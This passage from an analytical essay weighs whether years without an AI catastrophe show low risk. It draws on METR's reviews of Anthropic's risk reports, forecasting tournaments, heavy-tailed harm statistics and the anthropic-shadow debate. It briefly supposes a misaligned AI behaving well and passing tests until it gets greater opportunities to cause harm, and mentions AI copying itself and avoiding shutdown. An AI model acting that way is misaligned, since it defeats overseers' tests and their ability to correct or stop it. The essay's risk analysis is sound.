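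El Louadi was therefore right that AI was not improving itself autonomously, and that is still true. But his evidence that AI was not accelerating its own development is out of date. The lack of autonomy is little evidence about whether Good's theory is right, because the theory does not predict a runaway process while people still have to direct the research.

People outside the companies may also struggle to tell how close AI is to any such point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added the company's unreleased models. Even well-informed observers had underestimated it, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of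 only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Unable or unwilling

AI systems may have a record without catastrophes because they can't cause one, or because they can but don't. Anthropic's risk assessments show how much this difference matters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's previous report rated the same risk "very low". Anthropic argues, in part, that its record with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. *Risk Report* also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which is the main objection to step 3.

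Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

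Suppose a cashier has worked at a bank for four years without robbing the safe. Her record is good evidence of her honesty if she has had the keys all along, but almost no evidence if she has never had them, since a dishonest cashier without keys would have the same record. In the second case, the manager may still be right that the safe is secure, but his reason will stop applying once he gives her the keys.

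If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, AI's safety record so far is mostly due to the models' limited capabilities. Those limits are a good reason to expect few catastrophes from these particular models, but not from more capable ones, and AI companies are trying to remove the limits as fast as they can.

It may also be hard to notice when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its second assessment, was published in November and covers the risks that could arise if AI automates AI research. It agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. Anthropic's safety policy has another threshold, which is met when AI has made progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate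 before AI contributed much to research. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Crossing either threshold does not necessarily make a catastrophe possible. But it was hard to tell whether the models had crossed them, even with written definitions and experts with inside access to check, and there is no agreed definition of the level at which AI could cause a catastrophe.

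### The argument from gradual progress

A bank cashier who has never had the keys to the safe has still handled money in the till every day. If she were dishonest, small sums would probably have gone missing by now, so the manager has some evidence that she is honest. An optimist can similarly argue that if AI capability and harm grow gradually, moderate disasters should come before huge ones, so the absence of moderate disasters is evidence against huge ones.

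This is the best reply to the threshold model, and it can make even a short record informative. Suppose a pessimist expects AI to cause a disaster with at least a million deaths once a century, and expects disasters to be three times as frequent each time we lower the minimum death toll tenfold. He should then expect 0.81 disasters a year with at least 100 deaths, or more than three in four years, and the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 4%. Four years without one would therefore favor the view that AI is harmless over his by a likelihood ratio of about 25. If we counted only disasters with at least a million deaths, the ratio would be 1.04.

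The result depends heavily on how much more common smaller disasters are than larger ones. If disasters a tenth the size are only one and a half times as frequent, the pessimist should expect 0.2 disasters with at least 100 deaths in four years, and the chance of none is 82%. The calculation also assumes that the models of the past four years could already cause these disasters.

The optimist's reply can hold even if gradual progress produces something close to a threshold for the largest harms. Suppose a small attack takes five steps, a very large one takes twenty, and every step has to succeed. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time would complete the small attack in 17% of attempts and the large one in less than 0.1%. At 95% per step, the figures are 77% and 36%. The large attack goes from practically impossible to quite feasible with a modest improvement, but the small one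 becomes feasible earlier, so someone watching for small attacks would have a warning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain why this order is likely in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products around it and people have to change how they work. These changes take longest where mistakes are dangerous. An AI system will have to work well on less important tasks before anybody puts it in charge of something important. A system that followed its instructions in absurdly literal ways would fail at those tasks, long before anybody let it control a power grid.

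Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds reasons to doubt that AI would move quickly through the stages between weak and strong systems. She points out that feedback loops can be slow, since technology has long helped people make better technology without causing an explosion. She also argues that human power comes mostly from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations, and much less from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann to outdo a whole society. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

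These arguments make a sudden leap from harmless chatbots to human extinction less plausible, and they justify giving some weight to the absence of moderate disasters. But there are three reasons not to give it too much weight.

First, a misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well in minor roles, and pass the tests it met there, because it expected greater opportunities to cause harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. They may be right, but that depends on how good the tests are, which a clean deployment record cannot show. This objection applies only to harm that an AI causes on its own initiative, and gives no reason to think that criminals who use AI would skip smaller crimes.

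Second, AI capabilities can improve without sudden jumps and still improve quickly. Suppose moderate disasters become possible one stage before huge ones, and have a 20% chance of happening in each year of that stage. If the stage lasts two years, the chance of at least one such warning is 36%. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts one year, the chance falls to 20%. A shorter stage also leaves less time to respond to a warning that does come.

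Third, slow adoption in hospitals and power stations does not slow AI companies' use of their own models. Anthropic considers its internal use of its models a more likely source of catastrophic misalignment than its customers' use. Months before the public sees a new model, the company's researchers can use it to work on the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing about accidents in ordinary industries than about the process Good had in mind.

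### Telling gradual growth from a threshold

More years without a catastrophe will do little to settle whether the danger grows gradually or starts at a threshold. Other observations could help, and some may be available soon.

Grace pictures a slow feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but the boost fades or levels off as researchers run into other limits, such as the time experiments take. If METR repeated its study in late 2027 and still found progress at about twice the old pace, that would support her view. Progress at four times the old pace, without faster growth in computing power, would mean the loop was compounding. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of the present trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so we may find out soon.

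The sizes of the harms would also be informative if we compared harms of the same kind. If the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks grew steadily from thousands of dollars to millions and then to hundreds of millions as models improved, the danger of a much larger attack would be rising gradually and we could roughly predict it. If models became much better at hacking in tests while real-world damage hardly changed, the evidence would be harder to interpret. Defences might be working, or the new ability might not be useful to attackers yet. We could not learn anything about either possibility from chatbots' wrong medical advice, because an increase in bad advice does not lead to cyberattacks.

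For misalignment, the most useful comparison is between successive models that had a real opportunity to do harm and believed that nobody was watching. If the share of such opportunities they took rose or fell gradually from model to model, developers would have some basis for predicting the next model's behaviour. A jump between two models of similar design would be a strong reason not to make such predictions. If outside reviewers could one day say that a model had the ability and the opportunity to cause a catastrophe and repeatedly did not, the absence of catastrophe would be evidence about the model's character as well as its limits.

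## What failed warnings show

Some people take the years without a catastrophe as evidence about those who warned of one, as well as about AI. They reason that if experts have been raising alarms since 2019 and no catastrophe has come, the experts are probably wrong about the next model too. This inference is separate from the inference that the risk is low, and it can be right even when that one is wrong. A man who predicts every spring that an earthquake will destroy San Francisco in June soon loses his credibility, but the city is still at risk because it is near a fault.

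To judge the people who gave the warnings, we need to know what they predicted.

### Two well-known warnings

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write about a page of coherent text, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses it had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. These are everyday harms, far short of a catastrophe. The company called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", though people often recall the company declaring GPT-2 too dangerous for the public.

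OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) had reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no clear sharing of malicious code. They could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing, as they acknowledged. Their finding is also stronger evidence about the smaller versions than about the full model, which the public did not yet have.

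OpenAI's warning was probably too cautious about GPT-2 itself, but it was right about where the technology was heading, since people now use later models for everything on the list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a better criticism at the time when it objected to OpenAI "hinting about dangers without backing them up". That objection to missing evidence would have been fair even if people had misused GPT-2 as OpenAI warned.

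The second warning was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but gave no date or probability for a disaster. The laboratories did not pause and have since trained far more powerful models, yet there is still no agreed case of AI causing a disaster with more than 50 deaths. This counts a little against the view that those six months were especially dangerous. It does not refute the letter, because a person can sensibly ask for a pause over a danger she thinks is unlikely.

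A year without a disaster can refute the claim that AI will cause one by a certain date, but not the claim that AI might cause one and that we should therefore take care. Similarly, arriving safely doesn't show a driver that she was wrong to wear a seat belt. Some forecasts do have dates, but those dates haven't passed yet. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive within 5 to 20 years. That forecast is about ability rather than catastrophe, and nobody can call it a failure until 2043.

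Cautious warnings are easier to check when one person makes many of them. If a commentator has named thirty separate dangers and given each a 10% chance, and none has happened, he was either very unlucky or too gloomy, because the probability that none would happen was only about 4%. But this check works only if he gave numbers. Most public warnings about AI don't include them, so critics have reason to complain that they can never show the warnings were wrong.

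### A tournament of forecasts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the probabilities of various global disasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made their first forecasts alone and then argued in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

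Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Even the experts thought a disaster on this scale before 2030 very unlikely, so the absence of one since 2022 fits both groups' forecasts. If none happens before 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' first figure by a likelihood ratio of 1.003. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the argument either, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). It would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03.

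The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about AI but not about natural risks. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that the two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids. Their estimates for AI, which unlike asteroids has no usable base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases), differed by a factor of eight.

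In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. According to its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Both groups reasoned from the past, but they disagreed about which part of it AI resembles. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

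Neither tournament group was a random sample. According to the full report, as quoted in a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. Karger recalls that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were just wrong, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than most.

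### What the early results can tell us

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the speed of AI progress should now favour the experts by nearly 4 to 1, based on the medal question alone.

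The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Experts may expect fast change in their own fields, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with how much long-term risk they saw.

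So we cannot tell from the early results whose estimate for 2100 to trust. One reason is that predicting benchmark scores and predicting extinction require different knowledge. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that, under this assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who admitted being wrong about the speed of AI could therefore still think extinction much less likely than the experts do.

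Very small probabilities are also hard to state, and estimates may depend heavily on how the question is worded. Another comment on the institute's announcement describes a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that, in his personal view, experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect.

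The people in the 2023 debate looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

The lack of feedback may also affect how people forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. This supports the critics, although sceptics who give very low figures for 2100 are equally unlikely to be proved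 wrong soon.

### Apocalypses that never came

Another argument against such warnings, which does not depend on anyone's record with AI, is that people have often predicted disasters that did not happen. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming on 22 October 1844. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Others feared that computers with two-digit dates would bring down banks and power grids on 1 January 2000, or that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. If we count 100 such predictions, all false, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of being true.

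This is a good reason to begin by doubting any new prophecy, and it had some influence on the tournament. Alexander quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who found that many of his colleagues saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. But the argument does not show that the risk is negligible. The 1% it gives is higher than the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, and it would be 0.1% if we had counted a thousand false prophecies instead of a hundred.

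The cases on the list also have little in common. Miller relied on his reading of the Bible. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider safe, whereas many leading AI researchers are worried about AI. The date problem was real, and programmers spent years fixing it. People dispute how much trouble this work prevented, but when people have worked hard to avert a disaster, its absence is poor evidence that the warning was foolish. If we keep only the dangers that well-informed specialists thought likely, that nobody averted, and that have had time to happen, too few remain to give a useful frequency.

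Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject this use of history altogether, saying it "stands on shaky ground". That goes too far, because the tournament's forecasters made good use of past data when the cases were similar. History is better treated as a weak presumption against the warnings, which evidence about AI itself can overturn.

Specialists in infectious disease have also raised false alarms about a real danger. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Anyone who ignored all such warnings after that would have been right in most years but badly wrong about Covid-19 in 2020.

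Alexander describes the general problem in another essay, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. A security guard hears noises at night that always turn out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is no use on the one night there is a robber. His accuracy is misleading because missing a robber costs far more than checking a noise unnecessarily. If checking a noise costs $5 and a robbery costs $100,000, a guard who ignores a thousand noises, one of them a robber, saves $5,000 and loses $100,000.

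Similarly, individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The rule did well on average but would have missed the Olympiad gold medal. Alexander adds that experts who rely on such a rule without saying so can make everyone overconfident. If ten volcanologists each predict no eruption only because eruptions are rare, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the base rate.

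Mowshowitz replies in *Rock is Strong* that the rule is still a useful starting point. A guard uses it sensibly if he assumes a noise is the wind but gets up when he hears things being smashed. This seems right, so a long list of failed prophecies cannot replace looking at the evidence for the present one.

### What a failed warning should cost

Suppose a commentator says every year that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twelve months. We think she is equally likely to be well informed, in which case the chance is 10%, or an alarmist, in which case it is 0.1%. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 0.9 if she is well informed and 0.999 if she is an alarmist. After one such year, our confidence that she is well informed should fall from 50% to 47%, and our estimate of the risk in the following year from 5.1% to 4.8%. After ten such years in a row, the figures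 would be 26% and 2.7%.

If she had said 90% instead of 10%, a single quiet year would have reduced our confidence in her to 9%. How much a failed warning should lower our trust in someone therefore depends mainly on how confident she was and how often she has given the same warning before. It should lower our trust in other people much less, unless they were relying on the same reasoning.

People who signed the 2023 letter because they saw a small chance of disaster should still have nearly all their credibility, but anyone who was sure that the next generation of models would kill us all should have lost most of theirs and will need much better evidence next time.

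## Rare huge events and events that leave no observers

An accurate record of past disasters can still make a danger look smaller than it is, because the worst events may be so rare that none has happened yet, or may leave nobody alive to record them. The first problem applies to AI disasters of any size, but the second applies only to human extinction.

### Averages that leave out the worst

Suppose an insurer uses records of 1,000 accidents to estimate the average cost of an accident. If costs vary about as much as people's heights do, the average of the records will be very close to the true average. If costs are heavy-tailed, so that the rare, most expensive accidents make up much of the long-run total, the average of the records will usually be too low, because those accidents are probably missing from the records.

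The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. If we measure events in multiples of the smallest one we count, the chance that an event is larger than x is

x^(−α).

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. When α is 1.2, events above a given size become about 16 times rarer each time we raise that size tenfold. The long-run average is α/(α − 1), which is 6 here.

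In a record of 1,000 events, the largest will typically be about 316, the size that one event in 1,000 exceeds. Events larger than x cause a share x^(1 − α) of the long-run harm, and 316^(−0.2) is 0.32, so about 32% of the harm comes from events larger than the biggest one in a typical record. Leaving those events out lowers the average from 6 to about 4.1.

The exponential distribution has a much thinner tail. The largest of 1,000 events is typically only 6.9 times the average, and events larger than that cause about 1% of the long-run harm. Under either distribution, the next event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that distribution's typical maximum. On average, an event that exceeds it would be only about 14% larger than the maximum under the exponential distribution, but six times as large under the Pareto distribution.

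The result is sensitive to the exponent:

| Pareto exponent | Typical largest of 1,000 events | Share of long-run harm from larger events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 534 | 53% |
| 1.2 | 316 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 32 | 3% |

If the exponent is 1 or less, the long-run average is infinite, and the average of the record tends to keep growing as more events come in. Even at 1.2, the missing share shrinks very slowly as the record grows. It falls from 32% with 1,000 events to 22% with 10,000, and getting it down to 1% would take a trillion events.

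### The long peace

Wars are the best-known example of a heavy tail. In the early 20th century, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the frequency of wars falls as a power of their severity, as in the Pareto distribution. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that this pattern implies no fundamental statistical difference between rare catastrophic wars and common smaller ones.

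No war since 1945 has been as deadly as either world war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this "long peace" is part of a real decline in violence, with causes such as trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb disputed this in 2016, after a statistical study of conflicts over the past 2,000 years. They found that the distribution of death tolls has such a heavy tail that the average would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. They concluded that the true average is much larger than the recorded one, and that the gaps between the largest wars show no particular trend. Pinker had discussed the heavy tail in his book and did not claim that another world war was impossible. The two sides disagree about whether the decades since 1945 are evidence of a real decline.

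Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this with data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that a new war began every 1.91 years on average, and that battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Clauset compared this record with a model in which nothing about war ever changes. He concluded in 2018 that the relative peace would have to last "at least another 100 years" before it became statistically unusual, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*. Nautilus' interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* gives the figure as 100 to 140 years.

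A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. The 181 years of data contain two world wars. If wars of that size kept starting at the same average rate, the world would still have a 41% chance of going 81 years without one, as it has since 1945.

Pinker may still be right. Clauset's test uses only the dates and sizes of wars, and he says a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years. Anyone with good independent evidence that nuclear weapons or trade prevent wars can reasonably believe in the long peace already. But the quiet decades add little to that evidence, and they are twenty times as long as the four years in which people have used chatbots on a large scale.

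### Do AI harms have a heavy tail?

Researchers can study wars in this way because they have nearly two centuries of events measured in one unit. For AI, they would need a list of incidents with their sizes on a common scale, including small incidents that newspapers don't report. A short list would not be enough, because it would leave the exponent too uncertain. If the true exponent were 1.2, a sample of 100 incidents would typically give a 95% range of about 0.96 to 1.44. The average harm is infinite at 0.96, whereas at 1.44 only 12% of the harm comes from events larger than the largest one typically found among 1,000.

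Without a measured exponent, the best guide is how each kind of harm spreads. A chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose harms one patient, and although the same model may repeat the error to many others, each case remains limited. Malware and pathogens copy themselves, so one success can do thousands of times as much damage as a typical attempt. The Binance theft of October 2026 was millions of times as large as a $1,000 fraud. A gap that large is consistent with a heavy tail, but one case cannot establish one, and AI's share in that loss is unknown. So a heavy tail is a reasonable guess for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and a much weaker one for bad advice.

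Heavy tails also support pessimism less than one might expect. In the example with an exponent of 1.2, the average harm in the record is about a third below the true average. That error is serious for an insurer, but correcting it does not turn a negligible risk into a grave one. The absence of medium-sized events also limits the rate of huge ones, if both come from the same distribution. After four years without an AI disaster that killed more than 50 people, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such disasters is about 0.75 a year. If their sizes followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, disasters with more than a million deaths could then happen at most about once in 190,000 years. With an exponent of 0.5, the limit would be once in 190 years.

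So someone who thinks a million-death disaster is fairly likely has to believe either that the distribution of harms has an extremely heavy tail or that past incidents come from a different distribution than such a disaster would. The second is easier to defend. Past rates may not last as systems become more capable, and an AI seizing control of a country would be a different kind of event from a chatbot giving bad advice.

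### The anthropic shadow

The other reason to distrust the record is that nobody can find a human extinction in humanity's past. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given million years. After an eruption, intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving. On average, 500 planets have an eruption and intelligent life survives on 50 of them. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that makes 550 with anyone left to study the past, and 50 of those have an eruption in their history. People who estimated the chance of an eruption from their own planet's history would on average put it at about 9%, when it is 50%.

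In general, if the chance of a catastrophe is P and the chance of surviving one is Q, the share of survivors who find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is smaller than P by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which is 5.5 in the example. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already given the same figures. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues write that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

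Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no one could be around to observe. An asteroid 100 kilometres wide hitting Earth within the last million years would fall in the shadow, because nobody could be here to find the crater. They apply the idea mainly to natural hazards whose frequency people estimate from traces on Earth, such as impacts and supervolcanoes. The problem is smaller for supernovae, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies.

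### A way round the shadow, and Kent's objection

In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used cosmic-ray collisions to argue that particle colliders are safe. The anthropic shadow, if it exists, undermines this argument. Earth and the Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of such collisions, but if the collisions could destroy the world, only people on planets that happened to survive would be there to observe it.

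Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and in most scenarios we would have survived their destruction. The exception is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space destroys everything it reaches and expands at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or see what it had destroyed elsewhere.

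Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's formation date to rule out, with 99.9% confidence, vacuum decay rates above roughly one per billion years. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many habitable planets. If vacuum decay were common, most regions of space would not last long enough to produce a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier.

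Kent, who had criticised the earlier estimates of collider risk, also rejected this argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, he notes, a planet's chance of surviving its first four billion years is the same whenever it formed, so we cannot infer the rate from the formation date. The argument works only if a catastrophe could also prevent a planet from forming later in the same place, which an asteroid strike, for instance, could not.

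Kent is right about most of the scenarios, but his objection has much less force for vacuum decay, which would prevent later planets from forming. In the December 2005 version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes in an earlier version, and they rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also disputes their final figure for accelerators, a risk of at most one in a trillion per year. They assume that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster, whereas the most cautious reading of the physics supports a factor of only 10.

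### Thomas's argument that there is no shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid does not exist. He accepts the arithmetic about the 1,000 planets, which shows that if you know the chance of an eruption is 50%, you should expect survivors to find eruptions in only one period out of 11. But he thinks it does not follow that if you find eruptions in one period out of 11, the chance is probably 50%.

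Survival is evidence about the danger, and the figure of 5.5 doesn't account for it. Suppose the inhabitants of one planet find a single eruption in the past 11 periods. They consider whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| | Chance is 1 in 11 | Chance is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
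| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

If we take our survival for granted, the single eruption favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But our survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Together, the eruption and our survival favour the lower chance by 72 to 1, exactly the ratio we would get if eruptions were harmless and we just counted them.

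Thomas explains why this is no coincidence with a series of cases, each only slightly different from the one before.

1. Jacob flips a coin many times and counts the heads. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he observed.
2. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, and this time it never barks. A dog is more likely to stay quiet if there are few heads, but Jacob already knows how many there were. The silence tells him nothing more about the coin.
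3. Jill lives on Mars and studies Earth's eruptions. None of them has ended life on Earth, just as the dog never barked. She should estimate the chance of an eruption from its frequency, as Jacob did with the coin.
4. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows about its history. Unlike her, he would not exist if an eruption had been fatal. But the only relevant thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and this has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. He should reach the same estimate.

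Thomas argues that our survival can be good evidence despite the obvious objection of survivorship bias, because nobody picked out a surviving planet and then put us on it. The bias comes from how a sample is chosen. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. Thomas says it would be good evidence if the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100.

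The same reasoning makes Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect method unnecessary. Thomas calculates that if we take the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay at face value, we can rule out an average interval of less than 4.5 billion years with 95% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's method could rule out only averages below 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

### Replies to Thomas

Thomas expects disagreement about the step from the dog to Jill, because a fatal eruption, unlike a barking dog, changes how many people will ever live. On some theories of anthropic reasoning, which deals with what we can infer from our own existence, that number is relevant to the probability of an eruption. Thomas thinks we should be able to reason about chance in the ordinary way without first settling whether those theories are right.

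Rose (2024), in a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, found the paper persuasive. In the comments, Will Howard imagined a game in which a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Anyone still playing after many rounds has drawn no red balls, so Howard thought the player should treat those draws as weaker evidence of a safe jar than an onlooker would. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Players with safer jars survive more often, and ordinary Bayesian updating already accounts for this.

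Scott Alexander asked how the argument fits with the fact that most planets cannot support life. We were bound to find ourselves on one that can, so Earth's ability to support life is no evidence that such planets are common. Trammell answered that we can still infer from Earth's long history that Earth is safe, even if we can infer little about other planets.

Lukas Finnveden found a case in which survival is evidence of safety under two theories of anthropic reasoning, but the strength of that evidence does depend slightly on the theory. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, and they are equally likely to both face a 50% risk of extinction per period or both face a 10% risk. Someone whose planet survives one period should lower her probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36% if she thinks her existence is more likely in worlds with more observers. If she treats herself as a random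 member of whatever population exists, she should lower it to 39%.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, written two years before Thomas's paper, has a simpler test. Crisford (2022) imagines two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you held, because you could never have observed your own death, you would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But keeping the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives you about 1 in 1,000. Jonas Moss initially defended the view that survival is uninformative, but changed his mind partly because of this example.

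Crisford found that the anthropic shadow can hold if there are so many inhabited planets that some observers will exist at our stage of history whatever the risk is, and if we treat ourselves as a random pick from only those observers. Our survival is then not evidence of safety. But it is hard to see why we should leave out everyone who lived earlier, or what the same stage of history would mean for aliens. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that conclusions about life in the universe do not depend on which group of observers we choose, provided it is large enough. The anthropic shadow depends on choosing a very narrow group, which is a good reason to doubt it.

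### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

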